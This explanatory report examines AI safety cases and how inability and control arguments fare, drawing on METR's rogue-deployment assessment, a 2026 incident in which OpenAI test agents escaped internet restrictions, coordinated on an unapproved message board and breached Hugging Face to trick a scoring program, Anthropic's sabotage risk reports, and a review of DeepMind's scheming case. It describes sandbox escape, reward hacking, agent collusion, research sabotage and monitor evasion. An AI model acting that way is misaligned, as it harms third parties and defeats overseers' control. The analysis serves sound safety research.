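METR calls the exercise a pilot and says it did not design it to provide robust accountability. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without the public learning of it. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

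METR also acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. METR still stands by its conclusions.

Most of these concessions would tend to make the companies look safer. The finding that agents could start rogue deployments is therefore more convincing than it would be from a hostile assessor. The reassuring half of the conclusion deserves more caution, although METR tested the models itself and did not have to take the companies' word for it. METR expected that half to weaken within months as agents improved, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

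### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, came four months after METR's assessment period ended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models first got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, and that they also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on the models with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities.

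Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien (2026), in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the incident the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models autonomously compromising an uninvolved third party from start to finish. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. They do not seem to have been seeking freedom.

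A single escape disproves the claim that such agents cannot leave their test environment, at least for the barrier they got past. Failure to escape makes inability more likely without proving it. OpenAI had also withheld an affordance, internet access, and the agents obtained it anyway. When Balesni and colleagues wrote their caveat in 2024, it was a warning about future systems. A developer who now wants to rely on a capable agent having no internet access needs evidence of how strong the barrier is, so the argument is one of control.

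This happened more than once. OpenAI's technical report says that agents in training had obtained unintended internet access by 26 May, and that an internal team noticed some of this around the same time. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline and tightened the restrictions. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw.

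#### Poor stealth and slow detection

These agents were not especially stealthy. A monitoring tool raised an alert a week before their activity crashed the internal service on 4 July. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that it did not need to stop. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

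None of this contradicts METR's earlier finding, which was about agents facing an active investigation. Before 19 July, the agents were mostly not being investigated by anyone who understood what they were doing. Once OpenAI understood the problem, it began containing them within about a day. It could do this partly because the agents were working in test runs on its own computers, and it could stop those runs. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how long an agent with its own servers would last.

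It is stronger evidence about the danger of testing agents one at a time. Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate environment, used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose a single agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way through a barrier. An evaluator who watched it fail a few dozen times might call it incapable. If 1,200 such agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70 per cent:

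1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

Once one agent has worked out how to do a difficult step, it can tell the others, so they don't need the skill to work it out themselves. OpenAI says that pooling their work made the agents much more capable than any one of them might have been alone. The calculation leaves out the risk that failed attempts will expose the agents, which also grows with their number. Even so, a developer who relies on the hardest step in the chain has to show that it is too hard for as many agents as could realistically work on it together.

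#### Harm before the end of the chain

The incident does not show that agents can complete the whole chain. They started in an authorised test, on computing power that OpenAI was paying for. But they seriously breached Hugging Face without having to earn money or outlast a determined attempt to shut them down. An inability argument based on those steps would therefore not have ruled out the breach, though it may still work for a harm that takes months of independent operation, such as building up large funds.

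OpenAI defends its released products differently, with a control argument. The models in the incident did not have the cyber safeguards it uses in production, and its technical report says that its production guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe. For now, this claim rests on OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood Research did not assess how well the safeguards worked. Their agreement with OpenAI limited their investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack, and almost all of their data came from 7 to 13 July.

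OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If a model's weights are public, anyone can start a copy, so the first step of the chain is easy. No single company could find and shut down every copy, so METR's finding about surviving a shutdown would provide little reassurance. The developer would have to show that the model could not earn enough to cover its costs or keep itself running, even if nobody was looking for it.

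## Why is inability harder to argue when developers grant a model access?

When a company puts an agent to work, it pays for the servers and gives the agent an account, so the agent doesn't have to fund itself or hide the fact that it is running. This leaves it with fewer steps to complete before it could cause harm than a rogue agent, which has to complete all of them itself.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) defines insider risk as the risk that an insider with authorised access to information, networks, people or other resources does something damaging with that access, on purpose or by mistake. Access can include a "special understanding" of how the organisation works. One of the paper's human examples is a network engineer whose job gave him administrative access to San Francisco's fibre-optic network, and who then denied the city control over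 parts of it. Because he did not need to break in, testing whether he could hack the network from outside would have given the city almost no information about this risk.

AI models now have this kind of access. Pistillo and colleagues report that the US military uses models on classified networks, and that its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users, who can build agents that work with sensitive unclassified data. They call the insider risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. That claim goes further than their evidence about behaviour, because most of it comes from tests designed to provoke misconduct, and they acknowledge that models may not act this way in real use. But a developer who argues from harm inability already assumes that the model would try to cause harm, so access alone weakens the argument.

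### What comes with the job

| What the harm may require | A rogue agent | An insider |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Has to rent or steal it, and keep it | Uses what the company provides |
| A way into important systems | Has to get past their security | Has an account |
| The right to change code | Has to get it from someone who has it | Has it already, if it writes software for the company |
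| Knowledge of the systems | Has to work it out from outside | Reads the company's code and documents |
| Trust | Has to avoid attention | Works where staff expect to see it |

A model with inside access has one serious disadvantage, because the developer can watch it and switch it off. That helps the developer's case, but it is a reason to trust the developer's restrictions, not evidence that the model is incapable.

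The developer also loses much of the evidence it would use to argue inability. Companies give agents access to their code because the agents are good at programming, so they cannot also argue that the agents program too badly to do damage. An agent that can find the mistake ruining a training run knows what such a mistake looks like. The developer therefore has to find a skill that the agent lacks and the job does not require, such as concealment. This is why METR could find small rogue deployments plausible inside AI companies even though the same generation of agents could not earn money on the internet.

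### The same model with and without access

Suppose an act of sabotage takes five steps, and an agent with no special access has the following chances of completing each one. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at another.

1. Find a worthwhile opportunity: 0.5
2. Make a workable plan: 0.3
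3. Get the right to change the code: 0.2
4. Get enough computing power: 0.1
5. Finish before anyone intervenes: 0.4

The agent's chance of completing all five is 0.12 per cent, or about one in 830:

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0012

Now suppose the developer employs the agent as a programmer, and gives it the right to change the code and a supply of computing power. Steps 3 and 4 become certain, and the chance rises to 6 per cent, or about one in 17:

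0.5 × 0.3 × 1 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.06

The risk is fifty times as high, although the model is exactly the same and would get the same score on every capability test.

Granting a step removes its factor from the product, so it raises the risk most when the agent was worst at that step. Granting only the first step would have doubled the risk, while granting only the fourth would have multiplied it by ten. A developer arguing that a rogue agent is harmless can concentrate on the agent's weakest step, but that argument fails for an insider if the company completes that step for it.

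The real increase could be larger or smaller than fiftyfold. An agent that can read the code will probably also find opportunities more easily and make better plans. If its chances of succeeding at the first two steps rose to 0.7 and 0.5, its overall chance would be 14 per cent. But the company can monitor an insider closely, which might reduce its chance of finishing. Evaluators should therefore start their tests from the access the model will actually have. If they make the agent begin with no account and no computing power, they are measuring the 0.12 per cent chance, even if the company is about to deploy it with access that raises the chance to 6 per cent.

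### Sabotage and persuasion

Developers test models mainly for capabilities that people could misuse, such as hacking and weapons development. Balesni and colleagues add three capabilities that misuse tests usually omit but that matter especially for a scheming model. They do not claim the list is complete.

*Sabotage of AI systems* means planting or exploiting weaknesses in the infrastructure of a model's developer or deployer, with severe effects on the control, security or behaviour of that model or another. For example, a model might corrupt the training data of a safety monitor or start an unmonitored copy of itself. An agent that maintains this infrastructure already has many of the necessary technical skills, but it may be unable to make a harmful change that reviewers mistake for a harmless one.

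*Sabotage of AI research* means distorting how people interpret results. A model might convincingly fake the results of a safety test, or plausibly leave negative findings out of a report. This can be less demanding than good research, because a model does not have to discover anything to omit a finding. It is also hard to test for because honest models make mistakes too, so an evaluator who finds a flawed analysis has to work out whether the model could have done better.

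*Targeted high-stakes persuasion* means getting particular people to take extreme actions, including through coercion. The targets might be political leaders, company executives or staff who handle weapons. A stranger would first have to get a minister's attention, whereas an assistant that drafts the minister's briefings has it every day. The assistant might not need to be unusually persuasive in any one briefing if it could slant many of them slightly.

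### The case for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic (2025) tried to make a case about these threats for its model Claude Opus 4. It was a pilot, because the model had not reached the capability threshold at which Anthropic expected to need such a case. The subject is "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk to be very low but not negligible, and gave three general reasons:

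- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that require an agent to work alone for more than tens of minutes.
- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone prompts it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that remain stable from one interaction to the next.

The claims about reliability and concealment are inability claims, while the claim about goals concerns alignment. Some evidence on concealment came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must do an ordinary task while secretly completing a harmful one. When Opus 4 could reason in writing before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the harmful task, which made it easy to catch. Anthropic was not highly confident that it had brought out the model's full ability on such tests.

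Anthropic then assessed nine pathways to harm by how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest actions would be. Arguments from inability are most useful for the pathways that require difficult actions. For example, copying the model's weights to an outside server and running a self-supporting operation there would take sustained, complex work, and Anthropic counted the model's limited abilities as a moderate reason for reassurance.

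By contrast, Anthropic said that Opus 4 would need little sophistication to leak information it could already see. It considered leaks the least well-mitigated pathway and the one most likely to cause a significant incident, but thought they would contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct pathways would. The model's clumsiness with unfamiliar tools offered only weak reassurance. In a small test of 11 scenarios, run ten times each, Opus 4 found apparent evidence of severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI company and never sent data out. This is encouraging evidence about what the model tends to do, but any agent that can attach a file to an email is probably able to leak documents.

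Arguments from inability also offer little assurance against a model that deliberately does poor work on safety research, since this takes no special skill. Anthropic relied mainly on the model's apparent lack of inclination to do so. It also noted that people took part in all critical stages of the research, and estimated that this kind of sabotage was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a particular experiment.

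In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the overall risk was very low, but thought the concealment claim was too vague about which tasks it covered. A model may need written reasoning that a monitor can read to plan an elaborate sabotage, but it may not need any to keep quiet about a bad goal, which it could learn to do during training. Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

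METR also complained that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or corrupting training data. The difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and METR thought the models of the time could conceivably manage such sabotage if the company took none. A strict inability argument has to hold without precautions, so this objection weakens the inability part of the case more than it weakens the overall conclusion.

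### The case for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached the same conclusion about a much more capable model that the company's staff used heavily. It made four general claims. First, models trained by Anthropic's current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, consistent goals. Second, an alignment assessment found no such goals in Opus 4.6. Third, the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. Fourth, it has limited ability to reason out of sight and to carry out complex long-term plans, which makes ambitious harm very difficult "in the presence of the security and monitoring safeguards".

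That last condition matters, because it means the model's limitations are enough only in combination with the safeguards. Anthropic said that capability limits usually worked indirectly in its case, for instance by making it reasonable to trust a simple monitor. It listed them as a separate reason for reassurance only when they would directly stop the model from following a pathway. Between the two reports, this direct role shrank:

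| Pathway | Capability limits as a direct reason, Opus 4 | Capability limits as a direct reason, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent poor work on safety research | Weak | Not listed |
| A few targeted acts of sabotage against safety research | Not listed | Not listed |
| Leaks of company information | Weak | Not among the eight pathways |
| Copying weights out and operating independently | Moderate | Weak |
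| A lasting rogue deployment inside the company | Moderate | Not listed |

The remaining grounds for reassurance were mostly the model's apparent lack of bad goals and Anthropic's monitoring. For a lasting rogue deployment inside the company, Anthropic rated its monitoring as a weak reason for reassurance, and the evidence about the model's goals was the only moderate one. If that evidence were wrong, the other reasons would do little to make up for it.

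The remaining inability was also harder to demonstrate. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability that they no longer provided useful evidence of its limits. In one test, where a 300-fold speedup represented 40 hours of an expert's work, it made a program run 427 times faster. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They said it still struggled to manage a week's work by itself and to understand the organisation's priorities. Anthropic described the model as in a "gray zone", where it was unclear how far it was from the threshold.

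METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raises two major objections: that the alignment assessment used artificial scenarios, which the model may have recognised as tests, and that Anthropic gave very little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. METR doubted that the survey of only 16 employees would reliably catch new and worrying capabilities. Five of them had at first said that the replacement was likely or already possible, and changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

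METR rated its agreement with the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide bad goals as "Uncertain". This inability claim also supports the alignment part of the case, because an assessment that finds no bad goals is much less reassuring if the model could have hidden them. METR's early results suggested that the previous model, Opus 4.5, could sometimes evade monitoring competently with its written reasoning turned off. METR had not yet tested Opus 4.6 but expected that it probably could too.

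It still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was confident partly because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about the model, but Anthropic could not have had it when deciding whether to release the model. The record is also weaker evidence about use inside Anthropic, where the model had more powerful access than most customers would give it.

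METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. The only redaction reworded a minor point about how the model's training had changed. Since METR published substantial criticism, the veto power does not seem to have softened the review much, but readers have to rely on METR's account of the private evidence.

### When a model has more access than the case assumes

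Anthropic expected that, without further safeguards, Opus 4.6 would not get higher security permissions than a single insider. This may limit the model less than it seems, since most of Anthropic's technical employees had broad enough access to collect substantial amounts of sensitive information without running into barriers, according to what the company said in the Opus 4 pilot.

The comparison with one employee also leaves out scale. A company can run thousands of copies of a model, working for different people in different parts of its systems. METR pointed out that the model would presumably have far more places than any one employee to find a flaw or gain extra permissions, though it dropped this objection after Anthropic revised the report. Opus 4.6 had also tended to acquire API keys, which work like passwords for software services. A company's list of the permissions it meant to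 give such a model may therefore omit some that the model has picked up.

Anthropic argued that copies of the model would struggle to coordinate because they could communicate only in plain text that employees or automated monitors could read. METR replied that text may still cause a model to misbehave even if it looks harmless to people. In the later Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents shared their work on a message board that nobody had approved, which gave a more practical reason for doubt. Those agents were in test runs at another company, so the incident does not prove that Anthropic's monitoring would have failed, but it shows that readable messages offer little protection unless someone reads them in time and understands them.

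Developers can also give a model too much access by mistake. Suppose engineers mean to run a cybersecurity test on an isolated network, but misconfigure it and leave the model connected to the internet. A safety case based on the assumption that the model could attack only practice targets would then be wrong, even if its description of the model's skills was accurate. In the invented example above, this is like calculating a risk of 0.12 per cent when one of the difficult steps is already complete.

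### Can a developer keep access narrow?

A developer could give a model very little access and argue only that the model can't cause harm in that setting, rather than everywhere. This argument works for some jobs, such as that of the spam classifier described earlier.

Limiting access works much less well for agents, because access is a large part of what makes them useful. A programming agent that cannot change code can only suggest changes for someone else to make. Anthropic observed in the pilot that Opus 4's unreliability had limited how widely the company used it and what it let the model do, so more reliable models will probably get more access. Upgrading the model can then weaken the case for an insider's inability in two ways, because the new model is more skilled and, with more access, starts with more of the steps already complete.

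A developer that sells its model has even less control over what the model can access. Anthropic noted that customers can connect Claude to any powerful tools they like, and will not always tell the company or the model what those tools can affect. In the pilot, it counted governments' restricted use of Opus 4 as a strong reason not to worry about sabotage of their decisions, since governments are slow to adopt new technology. Less than a year later, Pistillo and colleagues described the spread of GenAI.mil, which suggests that such an assumption can quickly become outdated, although its 1.3 million users do not necessarily include the people who make important decisions.

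Anthropic made a similar adjustment for rival AI companies. In the pilot, it treated their limited use of Claude as a moderate reason for reassurance, but for Opus 4.6 it lowered this to a weak one. METR wanted Anthropic to go further and state openly that its case depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale with weaker safeguards. Readers could then check whether that assumption still held.

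Even when a model has narrow access, the developer has to explain what keeps it narrow. If the model could cause the harm without an enforced limit, the developer is making a control argument rather than an inability argument. Control measures restrict what a model can do, monitor what it does, or let people step in before the harm is complete.

The invented example shows how much this changes what the developer has to prove. Suppose it keeps the computing power in place but withdraws the right to change code, and that the agent gets round this restriction 2 per cent of the time:

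0.5 × 0.3 × 0.02 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.0012

The risk is back to 0.12 per cent, the same as for the agent with no access. But the developer now needs evidence for the 2 per cent figure, which depends on how well the restriction works against this particular model. If the restriction failed half the time, the risk would be 3 per cent.

To support such a figure, the developer would have to establish several things about the model's permissions:

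- The list of permissions is complete. It has to include indirect access, such as a user who runs commands on the model's behalf or another agent with wider permissions.
- The model cannot change the system that enforces the limits. An agent that maintains the company's login software, for example, may be able to grant itself an account.
- The limits hold for all the copies together. Ten agents might each have harmless access to one part of a system and be able to do serious damage by combining it.
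- People who are better than the model at getting round restrictions have tried to get round these ones and failed. Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show that the testers are better. They think it plausible for now, partly because testers can learn from failed attempts, while a model that fails is likely to get caught.
- The limits stay in place as the system changes. An engineer who gives an agent a new permission to finish an urgent job may not know that the safety case depended on its absence.
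- Nobody can steal the weights and run the model without the restrictions.

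## Can a developer show that a model is incapable of scheming?

An agent that maintains a company's payment software has the access and programming skill to redirect money, so its developer cannot argue that it is unable to do damage. The developer can still argue that the agent is unable to scheme, meaning that it either could not work out that it should hide its plans or could not keep them hidden, so people would notice in time to stop it.

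### Visible, obfuscated and hidden scheming

Balesni and colleagues call the necessary ability *scheming reasoning*. A model has it if, given a goal and a strong incentive to scheme, it can infer that an overseer with opposing goals could interfere, then choose a response and carry it out. It might cooperate until a better opportunity arises, evade or disable the oversight, or try to change what its overseers want. The payment agent, for example, would have to infer that an engineer checks its changes and would reject one that diverted money. It might then wait to make that change until she was on holiday.

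If a model cannot do this even with a strong incentive, it cannot scheme. If it can, people may still be able to detect its reasoning, and Balesni and colleagues distinguish three forms by how easy that is:

| Form | What the model can do | What the developer can still argue |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Scheme, but only by writing out its reasoning in a way that is easy to recognise | Anyone who reads the model's output will notice |
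| Obfuscated | Disguise its written reasoning, for example in code or by giving ordinary words other meanings | A monitor could see through the disguise, which is much harder to show |
| Hidden | Scheme without writing anything that people can see in this deployment | Very little, unless researchers learn to detect scheming in the model's internal workings |

The argument from visible reasoning works only if somebody reads the output and acts on it, so it is partly a control argument. It also depends on the deployment, because a model that has to write its plans on a scratchpad counts as capable of hidden scheming if nobody monitors the scratchpad. A company that stopped checking the scratchpad to save money could no longer make this argument, even if the model stayed the same. Some models may not need a scratchpad, as METR's early results for Opus 4.5 suggested.

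Balesni and colleagues describe a hypothetical deployment in which the argument fails. An AI company uses an agent to produce training data for other models, including one that will copy invoices into spreadsheets for a partner company. The agent could replace some payment addresses in the data with that of a cryptocurrency wallet it controls, so that the finished model would misdirect money. The company fine-tunes the agent on half of its tests for scheming reasoning, to bring out its full ability, and tests it on the other half. The agent passes most of the tests for visible scheming and shows some ability at obfuscated scheming. Staff will not always see its reasoning, so the company cannot argue that the agent is unable to scheme. It also cannot argue that the agent is unable to cause harm, because the agent succeeds at the wallet attack about half the time in a simulation.

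The company turns to control, where a model's inability to scheme is still useful in a smaller role. It first has a weaker model check the agent's output. It trusts this monitor because it fails even the tests for visible scheming, and so is unlikely to conspire with the agent. But the monitor is also too weak to recognise the agent's subtler attacks, so the company has to replace it with a more capable one that it cannot trust. The example is invented, but real developers could easily face the same problem, because many of the skills a schemer needs also make a model more useful.

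A model could also cause this kind of harm without being able to scheme. Balesni and colleagues point out that a person could train a model to insert security flaws under certain conditions, even if the model could not have come up with the plan on its own. To rule this out, a developer would need to show that nobody had tampered with the training data, that the model would fail even after such training, or that control measures would catch it.

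### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind published a scheming inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025. A team of outside experts examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026). As the reviewers describe it, DeepMind's argument runs as follows:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled people and at least basic situational awareness.
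2. Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.
3. Therefore, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

Situational awareness here means knowing facts about language models and how companies deploy and oversee them, being able to use those facts to reach a goal, and looking for more such facts. DeepMind argues for the need for stealth by comparing models to employees. Companies' oversight has historically been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company or taking it over, so DeepMind infers that a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those employees to do the same.

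If the first premise is true, DeepMind has to show only that one of the two abilities is missing. Suppose it is 80 per cent confident that the model lacks the necessary stealth, and 80 per cent confident that it lacks the necessary awareness. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that at least one is correct is 96 per cent:

1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96

But DeepMind based both judgements on the same kind of evidence, the model's failure on test tasks. A sandbagging model could fail both sets of tests on purpose. If the two judgements were always right or wrong together, having both would leave the confidence at 80 per cent.

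### How the reviewers worked

The review team had six members, who each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months altogether. They used Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers break a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, then search for defeaters, which are doubts about the case. A case is complete only when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

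The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the natural bias of a developer writing about its own model. They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. They criticized DeepMind's use of tests in one, its reliance on human oversight in another, and the lack of evidence about how the company manages safety in the third.

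The reviewers also praised DeepMind for making a clear claim that avoided the harder problem of proving alignment, and for designing thoughtful tests and publishing them for others to use. They found it unusually open about the structure of its argument and where it might fail. DeepMind had already identified ten of the 20 defeaters on the reviewers' list. The reviewers could criticise the case in such detail partly because DeepMind had made it so explicit, and they say the case's shortcomings reflect the state of the field.

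The reviewers were unsure whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. The official description of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but in its safety framework DeepMind calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers judged the case as if it supported a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it as research, it is harsh to fault the company for leaving out a hazard log or a numerical risk target, but the objections to the case's premises still apply.

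DeepMind also left important terms in the case undefined. It limited the case to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It did not define "severe harm" either, so the reviewers defined it themselves as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

### Does severe harm require exceptional stealth?

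DeepMind's argument for stealth depends on the premise that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The reviewers answer with two software failures. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, causing losses of over $460 million. In both cases, people with access to an important system caused severe harm without needing stealth, because the usual checks failed.

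Knight Capital's loss was well below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so it is a weak counterexample to a claim about severe harm. CrowdStrike's failure clearly meets the threshold.

Both failures were accidents, however, and DeepMind was concerned with a model that tries to cause harm. The CrowdStrike failure is still enough to refute the premise as written, which does not mention intent. If DeepMind narrowed the premise to deliberate harm, the accidents would be weaker evidence against it. Very few of the huge number of software updates that companies release cause a disaster, and a saboteur would have to find one of those few on purpose rather than release it by mistake, as CrowdStrike did.

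Finding it would take mostly technical skill, though, and much less skill at concealment. If an honest mistake can get past a company's checks, a deliberate copy of it probably can too, because the code is the same. The saboteur would also need to avoid suspicion only until the update went out. Fear of prison might deter an employee, but it is unclear whether anything comparable would deter a model. The accidents are therefore good evidence that a single act of sabotage can do severe harm without exceptional stealth.

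Incidents like the CrowdStrike failure are much weaker evidence about harm that takes months. People noticed that failure when their computers crashed, so we can learn little from it about whether a clumsy schemer could gradually take over a company. DeepMind's premise is more plausible for gradual harm.

The reviewers also mention Société Générale, the French bank that lost billions of euros in 2008 after a trader concealed unauthorised positions. This is a closer comparison because the trader deliberately deceived the people overseeing him. DeepMind could reply that he was one of the few people skilled enough to do this, but that is hard to judge without a definition of top human-level stealth.

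The reviewers also argue that even if ordinary oversight stops nearly all human saboteurs, it may not work as well on AI. A model can produce more code than people can realistically review, and thousands of copies may share the same flaw. People checking its work get tired and may come to trust a model that has been right many times. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions between 35 and 56 per cent of the time without being detected. DeepMind acknowledged several of these differences but did not show that oversight would still be good enough.

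The stealth argument is not purely an inability argument, because it relies on oversight. DeepMind is closer to claiming that the model is not stealthy enough to get past the people watching it. Some reviewers wrote in their initial notes that this confuses inability with control.

### Does severe harm require situational awareness?

The sources DeepMind cites for this part of the first premise support a weaker claim. The reviewers found that these sources treat situational awareness as a matter of degree and as relevant to safety, but do not show that "basic" awareness is the minimum needed for severe harm. One source also discusses failures that need no situational awareness, such as a model exploiting flaws in how its training rewards it.

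An agent may also get the information it needs from its deployment. If its instructions name the person who approves its changes, it does not have to infer that such a person exists. If it has a memory, it can learn about the company over many tasks. Something similar may apply to stealth, since an agent could cause harm through a series of actions that each look innocent to a monitor.

The reviewers describe ways a model could cause severe harm without either ability. In one, an engineer gives a coding agent access to systems close to Google's live services. The agent proposes a change that passes the automated tests, and a human reviewer approves it without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. The change later brings down cloud services used by airlines and hospitals. The agent only needs to be able to write and modify code.

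This scenario does not require scheming, so DeepMind could exclude it by limiting its main claim to severe harm *through scheming*, which the reviewers recommend as one fix. The change would make the case more accurate but less useful to someone deciding whether to deploy the model, because they would need another argument to cover accidents.

### What the tests support

Two of the reviewers judged the test results using confirmation theory, which measures how much more likely the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without a skill would fail a test 90 per cent of the time, while a model with the skill would fail 60 per cent of the time because the test also requires good planning. A failure is then only 1.5 times as likely from a model without the skill as from one with it. Someone who was 50 per cent confident that the model lacked the skill should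 be 60 per cent confident after seeing it fail.

The reviewers did not publish numbers like these, because they thought the estimates would be too subjective. They graded the evidence in words, on a scale that runs from strong confirmation to disconfirmation:

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are a good guide to the ability | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
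| Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on the tasks | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability DeepMind says it would need | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

These grades are the judgement of two people, who found the exercise valuable but said its results were not directly useful. Their reasons for the grades are more informative.

Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the support for DeepMind's claim. In one, the model had to find an opportunity for subversion and remove the evidence afterwards. In the other, it had to phrase forbidden content so that an automated monitor would miss it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both, as one would expect of a model without exceptional stealth. A third test required a long plan, so a model could fail it because it was bad at planning. The reviewers thought the other two tests were weak evidence against the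 claim.

In nine of DeepMind's 11 tests of situational awareness, the model had to realise that it could not complete a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers concluded that DeepMind effectively had about three distinct tests. Most of the 11 tests also took place in a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up over time.

In their counter-case about testing, the reviewers add that a model might notice the configuration file and choose to leave it alone. DeepMind would then wrongly record a lack of awareness. DeepMind also mainly tested the model by itself. The reviewers sketch a realistic deployment with 11 components, including memory, tools and monitors, and say DeepMind's tests covered only one of them.

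They also object that the tests can't show a low enough probability of failure. Safety engineers typically want it to be around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and no known method can demonstrate this just by observing how a system behaves. This objection would apply to any safety case that relied entirely on such tests, so it is a reason to want other kinds of evidence, but not much evidence of a flaw in how DeepMind designed its tests.

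The third counter-case proposes some of that other evidence. The reviewers want to know how DeepMind controls changes to the model, who has authority to stop a deployment, and whether anyone has checked that the testing software works. The last question matters especially for a model inside the company, which might be able to alter the software that tests it. Good answers would make the test results more trustworthy but would not show that the tests measure the right abilities.

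### A robotics company inherits the case

Two of the reviewers, Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield, later worked with others to find out whether a customer could use DeepMind's case. In their August 2026 study, the group spent 12 weeks playing the safety experts and decision-makers at a fictional robotics company, RobotCorp. The company wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write its robots' software, and hopes to treat DeepMind's case like the safety documents for any part it buys from a supplier.

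The case did not fit RobotCorp because DeepMind had written it for internal use. DeepMind could make assumptions about its own oversight, but a customer who buys the model does not get the people who oversee it at DeepMind. The threshold for harm was also far too high, so a model could satisfy DeepMind's claim and still cause harm that RobotCorp would consider a disaster. The reviewers' threshold was $1 billion, while RobotCorp considers harm unacceptable if it involves a loss of more than $10 million, a single death, or more than one injury.

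The team wrote a new case, with the goal of keeping the probability of unacceptable harm below one in 10,000 over three months. It allotted a quarter of that risk, or one in 40,000, to scheming. For scheming that reaches people through the robots' software, it planned three lines of defence:

- The agent lacks the ability to scheme, which is the argument inherited from DeepMind.
- Physical limits on the robots prevent injuries even if the code is bad.
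- Checks on the agent's code catch harmful changes before they reach the product.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that there was "a strong case for removing the inability related branch". Eleven of the 18 defeaters they listed applied to that branch. They had no good evidence that human and AI stealth are equivalent, or that every harmful scheme needs both stealth and awareness. The earlier review had also found only weak support for the claim that the model lacked these abilities, so their case relied on an argument they described as flawed.

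An extra line of defence, even a weak one, does no harm if it is independent of the others. But the inherited argument assumes that human oversight will catch any model without exceptional stealth, so it partly depends on the same checks as the third line of defence. If those checks failed, the inability argument could fail too, and counting both would make RobotCorp look safer than it was.

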